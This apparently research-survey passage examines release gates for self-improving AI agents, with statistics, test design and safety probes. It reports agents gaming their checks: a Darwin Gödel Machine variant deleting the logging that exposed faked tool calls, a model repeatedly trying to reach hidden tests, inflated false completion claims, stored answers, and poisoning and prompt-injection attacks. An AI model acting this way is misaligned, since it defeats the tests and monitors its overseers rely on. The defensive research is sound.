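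τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0.

The left side is the improvement that remains after assuming the worst about every measurement. In the earlier example, with 20% of tasks failing and a δ of 5 points, a gain of just over 4 points was enough. With a margin of error of 2 points on each quantity, the required gain rises to 2 + 0.82 × 7, or about 7.7 points, which is nearly double.

If β is the chance that these margins of error fail in a given step, the chance of adopting a candidate with no real gain is at most β. These chances add up over several steps. If they total 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the final agent has improved by at least the sum of the certified gains.

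The guarantee limits only the average change, so it is weaker than the no-regression rule. Cai and colleagues show that if the average change on previously successful tasks is at most δ, the average change within a group making up a share w of those tasks can be as large as δ/w. With δ at 5 points, a customer whose invoices are a tenth of those tasks could see reliability fall by 50 points. They also give a stricter condition that protects such groups, but it takes more data to check.

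The condition on user tasks can also fail. If a new `parse_amount` reads continental invoices, people may start to submit more of them. Cai and colleagues offer a correction for this shift, but someone has to set an upper limit on its size before the release, when there is little evidence to base that limit on.

### What the caution costs

Suppose a candidate fixes 5 tasks in every 100 and breaks none. It needs about 160 tasks on average to collect eight wins, or 320 runs, because both versions attempt each task. If chance adds three wins and three losses per 100 tasks, the average rises to roughly 270 tasks, or 540 runs. Dividing the error budget among 20 proposals raises it further.

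Wei and colleagues' fresh-task rule is more demanding. For 20 proposals and a total error of 5%, it requires 300 new tasks per proposal for a measured gain of 20 points and almost 4,800 for a gain of 5 points. The formula is conservative because it ignores how often the two versions agree. Planning for 200 proposals instead of 20 raises the number of tasks per proposal by only 38%, whereas halving the detectable gain quadruples it. Repeating the same tasks can reduce the noise in each result, but it does not add independent tasks.

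Confirming a gain takes even more runs as an agent gets better, because the remaining gains are smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the minimum number of runs needed grows in inverse proportion to the agent's remaining shortfall. When an agent improves from 90% to 95%, its shortfall halves, so the minimum doubles, and choosing tasks more cleverly can't avoid this.

HarnessLens, the system in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), counts every task run and model session against one fixed budget. It checks each candidate in two rounds and, once it has changed the original harness, includes fresh runs of the current version in the comparison. If the remaining budget cannot cover both rounds plus three units for retries, the system starts no new candidate and keeps the current version. This avoids using budget on an incomplete test, which could not justify a release.

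Allowing for chance also delays some good candidates. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement, worth about 18 points, *PACE* secured an average of 14 of those points. The rejected candidate that Cai and colleagues later confirmed as an improvement had gained 14.6 points on 48 validation tasks. After allowing for chance, the lower bound on that gain was only 3.8 points, and the gate required 5. Later runs on other tasks supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points.

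A gate should therefore record "not enough evidence" separately from "worse". If the incumbent hasn't changed, an anytime-valid test can resume with new tasks without discarding the earlier evidence. Finding out why an agent task fails often takes even less work. If the agent gets a total wrong because `parse_amount` misreads 1.234,56 €, a unit test on that text can show in one run what might have taken hundreds of agent runs.

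## Keeping the tests honest: who writes them, who sees them and what they miss

Running a test many times shows more reliably whether a candidate passes it, but not whether the test is a good one. Jarmak treats these as separate questions, because a checking program can run flawlessly on the right code and still fail to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour.

A test suite can let a bad version of `parse_amount` through in three ways. If the agent can change the tests, it can edit T8 so that 1.2 becomes the correct answer for £1,200. If it can see the tests, it can write a version that just stores the ten answers. And if the tests don't cover something that matters, a bad version can pass without cheating. None of the ten texts has a minus sign after the pound sign, so a version that reads £-15.00 as 15 passes them all and turns refunds into charges.

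Each failure needs a different fix. Locking the test files prevents the edit to T8 but doesn't prevent stored answers, and hiding the tests doesn't help with a format that no test contains.

### When the agent can change what the tests measure

The best-known case comes from an experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* on agents that sometimes write text resembling a tool's output instead of calling the tool. The researchers had the harness add special markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. A detection program then searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call.

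One variant got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The detection program then had nothing to find, whether or not the model was still inventing tool results. Another variant reduced the problem somewhat without removing the logging code, but it scored lower, so a gate that compared scores would have ranked the first variant higher.

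The agent did not need to edit the detection program, so locking that file would not have helped. The lock has to cover everything the score depends on, including any records the tool or harness keeps about itself.

A score's meaning can also change without any obvious trick. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding model by rewarding it for solved tasks while a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites the harness around it. The system uses a "test score" from the harness to choose which practice runs to learn from. In the original harness, this score was the share of tests passed, but some rewritten harnesses also added points for working habits, such as looking at the code before editing it. This didn't affect the published results, because the final evaluation used a separate, fixed rule. But the test scores weren't comparable between harness versions that calculated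 them differently.

*TDAD* (2026) presents a tool that helps coding agents avoid regressions. An agent repeatedly tries to improve the tool. The script that scores each attempt is read-only, and the system keeps a checksum of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Over 15 rounds, the loop accepted four changes, and the share of bug-fixing tasks solved rose from 12% to 60% on small samples of 5 to 25 tasks.

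A checksum takes little compute and is worth having, but it detects changes only in the files it covers, and something outside the agent's reach has to make the comparison. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, a checksum of the detection program would have shown no change.

The gate for `parse_amount` already has this protection, since the candidate can affect its score only through the number it returns. A tool that reports its own error count is harder to test fairly, because the gate needs an independent way to count the errors.

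### When the agent can see the tests

The coding tasks in *CoHARL* use hidden tests to check whether a repair worked. A rewritten harness could copy those tests into the model's input. Chen and colleagues disabled such copying in the starting harness and added an audit that rejects any proposal to restore access to the tests.

In one search, the stronger model made six proposals over six rounds, and the audit rejected all six as attempts to restore access to the hidden tests. The researchers inspected the code of the five harnesses that the system admitted in the main run and found no such access.

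The six refused proposals suggest that a model under pressure to raise a score may target the tests repeatedly, so an instruction to leave them alone needs a check to enforce it. All six came from a single search, so they can't give a general rate, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The refusals also don't show how many of the six would have worked, or how often the audit would reject an innocent edit. Reading the code doesn't rule out other ways for the tests to leak.

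Hiding a test also means hiding anything that reveals the test or its solution. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) measure how well coding agents fix bugs in conversation with a simulated user. They keep the tests, the original fix and the grading records outside the agent's workspace, and they forbid the agent to fetch the published fix. They also search the simulated user's hints for names that appear only in the original fix, because such a name could reveal the solution.

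An agent still needs some tests to work with, so the tests are usually divided into a visible set for development and a held-out set for the release decision. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), Claude Opus 5 repeatedly improves a program and can score its work on the development tasks during the run, but the system produces the held-out scores only afterwards. For `parse_amount`, the agent could see T1 to T10, while the gate also ran thirty other amounts in the same formats. A version that merely stored the ten visible answers would fail nearly all of the thirty.

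*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) summarises two benchmarks with different results on how much held-out tests add. In SpecBench, coding agents passed more of the visible tests than of the held-out ones, and the gap grew steeply as tasks got longer. In EvilGenie, a language model reading the agent's work was very good at detecting cheating, and held-out tests added little.

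Both findings could be right. A reviewer can easily recognise a table of stored answers, but a function that computes its answers and fails only on Swiss amounts contains nothing suspicious. Held-out tests catch that kind of error if they include a Swiss amount. Running them on a small tool also takes so few resources that there is little reason not to use both the tests and a reviewer.

The gate's designers must also decide what to tell the agent after a held-out test fails. If the gate returns the test's text and correct answer, the test is no longer held out. Returning only "rejected" reveals much less, but an agent with many attempts could still work out what the suite covers by changing one behaviour at a time and comparing the verdicts. Periodically replacing some of the held-out tests limits this.

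### Solved tasks and working tools

Tests may reveal little about a tool even if the agent never sees or touches them. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measured how much such tests can miss. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, worked through sessions of 11 tasks, such as decoding records in an unfamiliar format. It could write Python tools and reuse them later in the same session. The checks during a session graded only the answers to the tasks and never tested the tools directly.

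Kaliyev and Maryanskyy saved 222 of these tools and ran each one on 10 to 22 inputs that the agent had never seen, about half of them ordinary and half awkward. A tool's correctness is the share of these inputs for which it returns the right answer, from 0 to 1. They compared three procedures for making tools, two of them adapted from earlier research systems called ToolMaker and CREATOR:

| Procedure | Tools | Tools with at least one right answer | Average correctness |
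|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot: write the tool once, with no validation | 119 | 0 | 0.000 |
| ToolMaker-style: diagnose faults and rewrite | 19 | 0 | 0.000 |
| CREATOR-style: first decide whether a tool is needed | 84 | 7 | 0.049 |

Of the 222 tools, 215 (96.8%) got every held-out input wrong. On average, the tools ran without an error on about half of the awkward inputs, so most didn't simply crash. The agents solved 31 to 34% of the graded tasks in the same sessions, and no one could have told from those scores that almost every tool failed on new inputs.

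The tools didn't measurably help with the tasks either. In the main comparison, an agent that wrote tools once and kept them solved 35.8% of tasks, compared with 33.7% for an agent that never wrote tools, a difference well within the noise.

The held-out tests were possible to pass. Hand-written reference tools passed all of them, and in each of three runs Haiku itself wrote a record checker that got everything right. Running the reference tools also exposed two test cases that no tool could have passed because the correct answers were missing. The researchers repaired both, and no agent-written tool's score changed.

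There are still reasons for caution. The held-out inputs cover the full rules of each format, whereas the agent had fitted its tool to the task it was given. So many scores of exactly zero are also odd, because even a tool built around one example should usually handle a very similar input. Some tools may have returned the right content in a form that the tests didn't accept, which would be a fault in the interface rather than the logic. The original ToolMaker and CREATOR systems are also meant to be given reference tests, which these versions lacked.

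A similar gap appeared with a larger model, Claude Sonnet. In one session, the agent wrote a decoder and tests for it, and the decoder scored 50% on those tests. The agent scored 95% on the session's tasks, but the decoder got all 12 held-out inputs wrong.

These were all new tools, so the study doesn't show how often a rewrite of a working tool would fail in this way. It does show why a release gate should test the tool itself and not infer its quality from the agent's task results. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a passed test validates code only under particular conditions, and that evidence of an agent's improvement has to come from held-out tasks.

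### Measuring the wrong thing

A test suite can cover much of a tool's behaviour and still fail to measure the result that matters. In Park and Choi's experiment, an agent edited a sign-up website to try to increase sign-ups. Ordinary code tests could not show whether it had succeeded, so a program simulated a group of users, whose decisions depended on four features of the site: a clear button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent had no access to the simulator.

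Park and Choi divided the 54 cycles mentioned earlier equally among three gates, so the gate that trusted the agent's constant claims of improvement judged only 18 of them:

| What the gate relied on | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that reduced sign-ups | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | 18 | 10 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 9 | 4 | 86.7 |
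| The simulator | 8 | 0 | 113.0 |

All three started from an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The figure for the simulator is necessarily zero because its gate accepted only measured gains.

The stronger model was more critical than the agent, but it rejected three of eight real improvements. In one cycle it approved a new banner and a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. It had reviewed the page without any information about how users would respond.

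Chen and colleagues saw a worse effect in an early trial of *CoHARL*, in which part of the reward came from a model's assessment. Within ten training steps, the rate at which the agent falsely claimed to have finished rose from 31% to 78%. Even without such claims, submitted work is weak evidence that a task has been solved. Jarmak reports that one model submitted work in every trial but passed an independent check in only 44% of them.

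Park and Choi's figures come from a pilot with three runs per gate and one agent model. They chose how strongly each feature affected the simulated users, and different settings would change the share of harmful changes. They also changed the main measure after drafting their plan. The draft counted an accepted change as a failure only if its effect was exactly zero. Under that definition, all three gates would have had no failures, because the bad changes they accepted reduced sign-ups. The new definition makes more sense, but the late change is another reason to treat the study as exploratory.

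The simulator also did not account for whether users' email addresses were verified. When the agent removed the verification step, sign-ups went up, and the simulator counted this as an improvement. The stronger model flagged that the site would merely collect unverified sign-ups, which seems a sound objection for a real business. No separation between agent and gate could have prevented this, because the measure left out something the business would want. The remedy is to add a test that fails any version without email verification.

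In a variation of the experiment, the agent saw only whether the simulator gate had accepted a change, not the gate's measurements. The site ended with an average of 110.0 sign-ups, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the measurements. With only three runs of each version, this weakly suggests that a gate can withhold its measurements without slowing the agent much.

### Breaking the tool on purpose

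Mutation testing can reveal gaps in a test suite before a release by putting faults into a working tool and checking whether any test fails. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies the same idea to a safety checker.

Soni's system runs AI agents under the rule that no action may go ahead without a single-use permission token. A checker examines all 291 states reachable in a small model of the system and confirms that none of them breaks the rule. Because a faulty checker might also report no violations, Soni tests it on models with deliberate faults. In one, an agent acts without a token; in another, it uses a token twice; and in a third, it keeps acting after a supervisor has stopped it. The checker has to reject each model and produce the shortest series of steps that leads to the violation (four, five and eight steps respectively). These rejections are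 part of the test suite, so a change that stopped the checker from finding these faults would fail the tests.

The same exercise is easy for `parse_amount`. Starting from a version that passes all ten tests, someone could introduce five faults, one at a time:

| Fault | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| Ignores minus signs | T6 |
| Rounds to whole numbers | T2, T3, T4, T9 |
| Returns 0 when the text contains no amount | T7 |
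| Misses a minus sign that comes after the pound sign | none |
| Stores the ten answers and finds no amount in any other text | none |

The suite catches three of the five faults. Adding £-15.00 as a test would catch the misplaced minus sign. It would also catch the stored answers at first, but an agent that can see the new test could store an eleventh answer, so that fault needs a held-out test.

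This method finds only the gaps that somebody thought to look for. A language model can help by writing many faulty versions, much as GPT-5.4 did for *Small but Mighty*.

### Adding tests

Soni's developers make it a rule to write the tests for a feature before the feature exists and to rerun the whole suite on every change. Any change the agent proposes must then pass tests that the agent didn't choose. The suite keeps the old tests, so a new feature can't break behavior they check unnoticed.

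Soni reports that the suite grew from 122 tests to 563 over six major releases, that all 563 pass in the latest one, and that the original six safety rules never had to change. This is a single author's account of their own system. It shows that one developer could keep up the practice as the software grew, but the number of tests is weak evidence of how much they cover.

A new test can itself be wrong, and *UserSWE* has a simple check for this. Before a bug-fixing task enters the benchmark, Wu and colleagues run its tests on the code both before and after the original fix:

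| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the repaired behaviour | must fail | must pass |
| Tests of behaviour that already worked | must pass | must pass |

A test of the repair that already passes before the fix can't show that the fix repaired anything, and one that still fails afterwards may be wrong or impossible to pass.

A release gate can use the same check. Suppose the company wants `parse_amount` to read the Swiss amount 1'234.50. The gate counts this test as a possible fix only if the incumbent version fails it. Someone also confirms that a correct solution passes the test, which would catch a wrong expected answer such as 1234.05.

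Writing tests first makes the second half of the check harder, because no correct version exists yet. A person can write a reference solution, which doesn't have to be fast or tidy. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found two broken test cases with their reference tools, which suggests that the effort is worthwhile.

Under the no-regression rule, an impossible test does little harm, because the incumbent fails it too and a candidate that fails it has caused no regression. A test that expects a wrong but achievable answer does much more harm. A faulty candidate gets credit for passing it, and every later version must then repeat the error to pass the gate.

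Tests that the incumbent already passes can't count as evidence of a fix, but they can protect existing behaviour. If the incumbent wrongly reads (£250.00) as 250, an agent could propose a test that requires 250. The incumbent would pass, and the test would then block every correct repair of T10. Whoever approves new tests therefore has to confirm the correct answer to each one, even if the incumbent already passes it.

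A changed suite also makes old results out of date. Jarmak recommends tying each verdict to the exact version of the code, the checking program and the environment. Wu and colleagues store a fingerprint of the grading set-up with each admission result and treat the result as out of date if the fingerprint no longer matches. For `parse_amount`, whenever the suite changes, the gate should retest the incumbent before it judges another candidate.

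### Retiring a test without dropping an inconvenient one

Some tests eventually have to be removed, either because the requirement has changed or because the test demands one particular design when others work equally well. But an agent that could delete tests could release the version that turns £1,200 into 1.2 just by removing T8.

In Soni's system, the agent may propose changes to the safety policy, which creates a similar problem. Changes that tighten the policy take effect automatically, while those that loosen it need a person's approval. Removing a test loosens the gate, so it should need approval too. The agent can still usefully report that a test looks wrong and explain why, but its report shouldn't affect whether the candidate it has just submitted passes the gate.

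A decision to drop a test is easier to trust when it starts from a changed requirement instead of a failed candidate. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that retrains a customer-service agent and generates its tests from the company's current written policies, which business staff revise on their own schedule. The system freezes the tests while it evaluates a candidate, and a person approves each promotion. An old test disappears when the policy behind it changes, whether or not any candidate was failing it. The system could still misread a policy and generate a wrong test, so someone needs to check the new tests as well.

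Suppose the accounts department decides that "no charge" should return 0, because its software can't handle an empty value. The person responsible for that requirement replaces T7 with a test that expects 0. The incumbent fails the new T7 and now passes seven tests out of ten, and the next candidate can fix that failure. The person replacing the test can do so without knowing which candidates are waiting.

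A test that is too narrow should be replaced rather than deleted. In one *UserSWE* task, the original test called a function for estimating battery level by the project maintainer's name for it. An agent wrote a function that gave the same 22 results but had a different name, so the test failed. The system rewrote the test to find the function by its form and kept all 22 expected results.

Wu and colleagues accept such a rewrite only if it meets four conditions:

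1. The rewritten test passes on the agent's version.
2. No test of existing behaviour fails on that version.
3. The rewritten test fails on the original code.
4. A reviewing model agrees that the rewrite still tests what the user asked for.

A separate judging model writes the replacement test, not the agent under test, and the reviewer comes from a different company's family of models. The system granted 51.2% of the requests and refused 62. In 47 of the refusals, the replacement test failed on the agent's version or broke existing behaviour. In six, it passed on the original code and so proved nothing. In the other nine, it passed every run but left out part of the required behaviour.

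Those nine show the limits of mechanical checks. The percentages imply about 65 granted requests, so the reviewer judged roughly one in eight of the rewrites that passed every run to be wrong. The reviewer may also have approved some bad rewrites.

Mistakenly approving a rewritten test affects the score on one task in a benchmark, but in a release gate the test stays in the suite and constrains every later version, so a person should make the final decision. That person should also know that the test was rewritten to fit a particular candidate, since the first condition requires that candidate to pass.

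It also helps to keep running retired tests without letting their results block a release. Suppose someone retired T8 by mistake and the agent then submitted the version that misreads £1,200. The gate would let it through, but the log would show a newly failed test next to the name of the person who had retired it.

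## Which harmful proposals the guards stop, and which they miss

Each guard catches some of what the others miss, so no single guard has to catch everything. We can look for faults that get past all of them by taking several bad versions of `parse_amount` and checking which guard would refuse each one. Six of the faults below are already familiar. The seventh concerns a precaution in the incumbent, which returns "no amount" when a text contains two different sums, such as "deposit £500, balance £5,000", so that a person looks at the invoice. None of the tests contains such a text.

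| What the candidate does | First guard to stop it | Condition | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports a module that can open network connections | Static policy check | The module is not on the allow-list, and the policy also bans loading modules indirectly | Harm that needs only permitted modules |
| Requests access to a folder that the incumbent can't read | Static policy check | The sandbox enforces the declared permissions | Misuse of access the tool already has |
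| Changes the expected answer to T8 | Static policy check | The tests, and everything else the score depends on, lie outside the files a candidate may change | Wrong tests that a person has approved |
| Never finishes on certain texts | Sandbox | At least one test uses such a text | Texts that cause a hang only in real use |
| Fixes T9 and T10 but fails T8 | No-regression rule | Some test covers the lost behaviour | Losses that no test covers |
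| Stores the ten visible answers | No-regression rule, with held-out tests | The agent can't see the held-out tests or work them out | Errors in formats that neither set of tests contains |
| Fixes T9 but drops the precaution about two sums | None | Somebody would have to write a test for it first | Every other precaution that nobody has written down |

These verdicts are based on how the guards work, not on trials, but some of the patterns are common in practice. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, cites audits in which self-improving agents often weakened tests or edited scoring scripts when they had write access to those files. It also cites automated searches that produced programs with stored answers, which passed every visible check and failed completely on held-out inputs.

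The version that drops the precaution contains nothing forbidden and finishes quickly. It also reads continental amounts correctly, which fixes T9, so the gate admits it. An agent could easily make this change without bad intent, by removing a check whose purpose isn't obvious while simplifying the code. After the release, the gate compares every later candidate with a tool that already lacks the precaution, so the no-regression rule will never bring it back.

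### Changes that stay

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, tested how well harmful changes survive in Hermes, an open-source agent framework designed around self-modification. They tried 40 attacks on confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy. All 40 payloads persisted, and Hermes's own security scanner blocked only one, so it gave little protection when the agent changed itself. It is unclear how a blocked payload could also persist, so the two counts may measure different things. A payload that persists also hasn't necessarily done any damage.

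Citing earlier work, Shah and Kathrotia report that poisoned training tasks can lead a self-modifying agent to adopt lasting unsafe rules. An attacker therefore doesn't need continued access to cause harm.

Lin and colleagues conclude that fixed defences are structurally inadequate for agents that can rewrite every part of themselves, because these agents can also rewrite their guards. This is a good argument against building the guards into the agent, but a weaker one against a gate that the agent can't edit. Shah and Kathrotia require this separation, so that the editable harness never controls its own permissions, grading or audit logs. The gate must still cover every route by which a change can become permanent.

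### Harm outside the tests

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurements of unsafe tools. It tested eight models on 25 pairs of similar tasks, with each pair built around a different known weakness. In the first task, the agent could write a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive into a folder. In the second, careless use of that tool could do damage, such as when an archive was crafted to write files outside the folder.

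On average, 65.5% of the cases ended unsafely, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The causes divided almost evenly:

| Cause | Average over the eight models |
|---|---|
| The tool itself was vulnerable | 34.5% |
| The tool was secure, but the agent used it unsafely | 31.0% |

Even a perfect release gate could have prevented only about half of these failures, because it checks only tools. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list of fields such as name and phone number. It then used the tool on medical records, where age and postcode can also identify a patient, and left both in. The tool would have passed any reasonable test written for customer records.

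Shao and colleagues chose every case to expose a weakness, so the 65.5% doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary work. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and there was no gate to stop the new tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, which may be why it had the lowest unsafe rate of the eight. Shao and colleagues suggest a static scan of every new tool and a second check by a model whenever the agent reuses one, but they tested neither.

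The second check addresses a risk that a release gate can't, because the gate runs before anyone knows what the tool will be used for. As a small example, a version of `parse_amount` that is safe for drafting a budget may be unsafe for making payments, where misreading a rare format has worse consequences.

### Behaviour that depends on the conditions

Shao and colleagues point out that malicious code in public projects may stay dormant during initial testing and act only on particular inputs, which the tests may not include.

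An agent could introduce such behaviour by copying outside code into a candidate. To test whether agents would notice malicious code, Shao and colleagues hid it in eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of the samples. When the instructions told the agent to assess the project's safety first, its refusal rate rose to 69.0%, and another model's rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. Current models may do better, but a reviewer that misses three in ten malicious samples after an explicit warning is a poor final safeguard.

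A gate can reduce this risk by recording which lines of the candidate run during the tests. Shah and Kathrotia describe a related check, which confirms that newly added code runs, so that unused code can't pass by chance. If part of a new `parse_amount` never runs, the gate can hold the candidate until somebody adds a test that reaches that part.

The gate shouldn't delete code just because it never runs, since rarely used code is often a precaution, like the check for two sums. Measuring the incumbent in the same way would have shown, before any rewrite, that no test reached this check. Such gaps are probably common. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits of open-source agent projects in which automated tests covered fewer than half of the lines and branches in the code that deals with the language model.

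Full test coverage doesn't prove safety, because running a line once doesn't show that it behaves well on every input. Coverage mainly helps test writers decide where to look.

### Tools that are safe alone

Two tools can each pass the gate and still be dangerous together. Suppose one reads customer files and has no network access, while another posts messages and can't open files. Neither can leak a file by itself, but an agent that uses both can read a customer's details with the first and post them with the second.

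Checks on individual tools are poorly suited to finding harm that arises only when tools are combined. According to *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026), leading scanners flagged none of 32 tools that were harmless alone but dangerous in combination. The sandbox and tests have the same limitation if they run only one tool at a time.

The gate therefore needs a rule for the whole set of tools. It could list what each tool can read and where it can send data, and require a person to decide whenever a release would connect private data to an outside channel for the first time. A rewrite that keeps the old permissions is less likely to create such a connection than a new tool, but it can still do so by returning more data than before. If `parse_amount` started to return the whole invoice with the number, any tool that received its result would also get the customer's details.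 A test that checks that the tool returns only a number or "no amount" prevents this.

### Safety tests as a condition of release

The simplest way to protect a precaution is to add a test for it. For `parse_amount`, someone could add "deposit £500, balance £5,000" to the test suite, with "no amount" as the expected result. The current version passes this test, so under the no-regression rule every later version must pass it too.

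The same idea applies to agents as a whole. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of probes before and after each proposed change. If a candidate does the tasks as well as before but gives its tools more authority, skips a required confirmation or refuses fewer harmful requests, the system should narrow the change, quarantine it or send it for review.

In *Safe Personal RSI*, Pei, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this kind for Kicker, a personal health assistant. The gate covers only changes to the assistant's written instructions. The tools, code and model stay fixed, so the results apply to tool rewrites only by analogy.

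The 29 test cases use invented mailboxes. In 28 of them, an outsider sends a message meant to redirect the assistant, for instance by claiming that a refund depends on forwarding a medical summary. In the other, the owner has authorised sharing health information, which tests whether the assistant has become too cautious. The gate checks for five kinds of violation, including unauthorised disclosure, unauthorised commitments and false reports of what the assistant did.

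Let R_j(v) be the share of a version's runs with a violation of type j. The gate adopts a candidate only if it meets these conditions:

- Both versions have at least five completed runs, with none left incomplete.
- The candidate's highest R_j is at most 0.1.
- That figure is no higher than the incumbent's highest R_j.
- The candidate is at least as useful as the incumbent, or nearly as successful and clearly cheaper to run.

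The gate also vetoes an attempt if the failure search confirms a failure on a case labelled as unauthorised disclosure, even if a later repair appears to fix it.

Pei and colleagues tested the gate with two deliberately risky edits. The "autonomy" edit encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers and report briefly. The "stress" edit also pressed it to clear the inbox, share requested details and stop asking questions. Each edit could have up to four attempts per model. The table gives the number of violations in 140 attack runs:

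| Model | Edit | Original instructions | With the edit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | autonomy | 0 | 0 | refused four times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | stress | 0 | 1 | refused four times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | autonomy | 0 | 1 | admitted |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | stress | 0 | 12 | refused four times |
| Qwen3-14B | autonomy | 21 | 39 | refused four times |
| Qwen3-14B | stress | 21 | 55 | refused four times |

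The gate refused 20 of the 21 attempts, but that count overstates how much harm it prevented. It clearly prevented harm in the last three rows. With GPT-5.6 Sol there was almost no harm to prevent, and seven of the gate's eight refusals were about usefulness. The autonomy edit on that model caused no violations in the final runs and scored 0.948 for usefulness, compared with 0.949 for the original, so the four refusals of that edit may reflect little more than noise.

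The system can try to repair a failing edit up to twice before each decision. None of 20 repairs made from standard templates passed the system's checks. In a separate experiment on GPT-5.6 Luna, another model rewrote the faulty instructions, and violations fell from 9 in 84 runs to none. The assistant also completed its task safely in all 87 runs, up from 78. A handwritten general rule about the owner's authority did equally well, so people who already know what they want to forbid may as well write the rule themselves.

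The thresholds have three weaknesses that a tool gate should avoid. The first is that they compare only the highest violation rate. Suppose the incumbent discloses private data in 8% of runs and gives false reports in 2%, while the candidate does each in 8%. The highest rate is still 8%, so the candidate meets both risk conditions even though the combined violation rate has risen from 10% to 16%. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Comparing the rate of each violation type separately would prevent it.

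The gate can also pass a bad candidate by chance, because it uses measured rates without any margin for error. If each of the 16 development cases runs once, a candidate can have one violation of a given type (6%) but not two (12.5%). A candidate whose true rate for that violation is 20%, twice the limit, would still meet the limit about 14% of the time.

The fixed limit of 0.1 can also block safety improvements. If the incumbent commits a violation in 30% of runs and a candidate in 15%, the gate refuses the candidate and keeps the more dangerous version. It would be better to accept the candidate and alert a person that both versions exceed the limit. For a predictable tool like `parse_amount`, treating each safety test as another test under the no-regression rule avoids all of these problems.

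Safety tests don't replace the sandbox. In a separate check of the same assistant, a request to write a draft under read-only permission reached the simulated mail service, which refused it. The request got that far because the assistant's own software never compared it with the permission, a flaw that better instructions would not have fixed.

An archived version keeps the score it earned before new safety tests were added, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend retesting archived versions whenever the safety policy changes.

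### How to measure a gate

To find out what a gate misses, testers have to submit candidates whose quality they already know. The number of refusals doesn't show how good a gate is. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* reports 1,062 rejected rules, but does not guarantee that the admitted rules are free of unseen regressions.

Two rates then describe its errors:

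missed harm = harmful candidates admitted ÷ harmful candidates submitted

wrongful refusal = good candidates refused ÷ good candidates submitted

A report should give both the share of harmful proposals the gate admits and the share of good ones it refuses, because a gate that refuses everything admits no harmful proposals but is useless. Suppose testers submit 40 harmful and 40 good versions of `parse_amount`, and the gate admits 6 of the harmful ones and refuses 8 of the good ones. The missed-harm rate is 15% and the wrongful-refusal rate is 20%.

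The risk to users depends on what share of the agents' proposals is harmful. If 5% of proposals are harmful, about 1% of the releases from this gate will be harmful. If a hostile influence makes half of the proposals harmful, the figure rises to about 16%.

Miss rates measured on small samples are also uncertain. A gate that stops all 40 harmful candidates in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 harmful candidates with no misses.

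*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) compares the same agents with and without a gate. The agents worked on a credit pipeline in which an automated screen flags certain cases. After a change in how a rule was interpreted, the screen raised too many false alarms, and the agents proposed repairs. The gate admitted 144 changes in 90 runs, and none of them made the true error worse. Without the gate, the agents adopted 309 changes that made it worse.

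Measuring only false alarms would have hidden the difference. In one setting without the gate, false alarms fell to the ideal level because the screen had mostly stopped flagging anything, and it missed 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged. These "repairs" also caused 940 extra errors during the adjustment, compared with 780 if the screen had been left broken.

With the gate, the screen missed 1.8 to 1.9% of such cases at medium severity, the same as an ideal version, so the gate can't have refused every useful repair. The count of zero harmful admissions is harder to interpret, because it would be zero by design if the gate measured error on the same cases that researchers later used to count harmful admissions.

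Tests of a guard should also measure how much it discourages harmless changes, which security measures alone would miss. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes a defence that warns an agent when it rewrites a skill that may contain malicious code. Across six models, the defence cut one measure of attack success from 20.3–41.8% to at most 1.8%, but the agents also copied harmless helper code less often, by up to 11.7 percentage points.

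It also matters which guard stopped a harmful candidate. If the candidate fails because of a typing error, its failure is no evidence that the policy works. Testers can run every guard on each candidate, even after one has refused it, and count how many candidates each guard would have stopped alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without such a comparison, their refusals of attempts to reach the hidden tests don't show that both of their safeguards were necessary.

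The tools around the guards also need to be tested with planted faults. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write both programs that check the answers of automated solvers and mathematical proofs that those programs are correct. When Philipp planted defects to test the system's gates, the proven checkers stopped every attack. The ordinary tools that enforced the process had six gaps that let defects through, which Philipp fixed and retested. Those tools run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that deliberately tried to disable them might still succeed.

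One of Philipp's planted faults made a checker print "verified" whenever it rejected something. The faulty version still passed formal verification because the proof at that time didn't cover the final step of reporting the result. A release gate could fail the same way if its tests found a regression but the controller misread the result.

The program that counts incidents also needs testing. Hickey gave the detector for forbidden file reads three examples: a forbidden read that succeeded, a forbidden read that the system blocked, and a permitted read. The detector had to count only the first. Without such a test, a count of zero from a broken detector would look like evidence of good behaviour.

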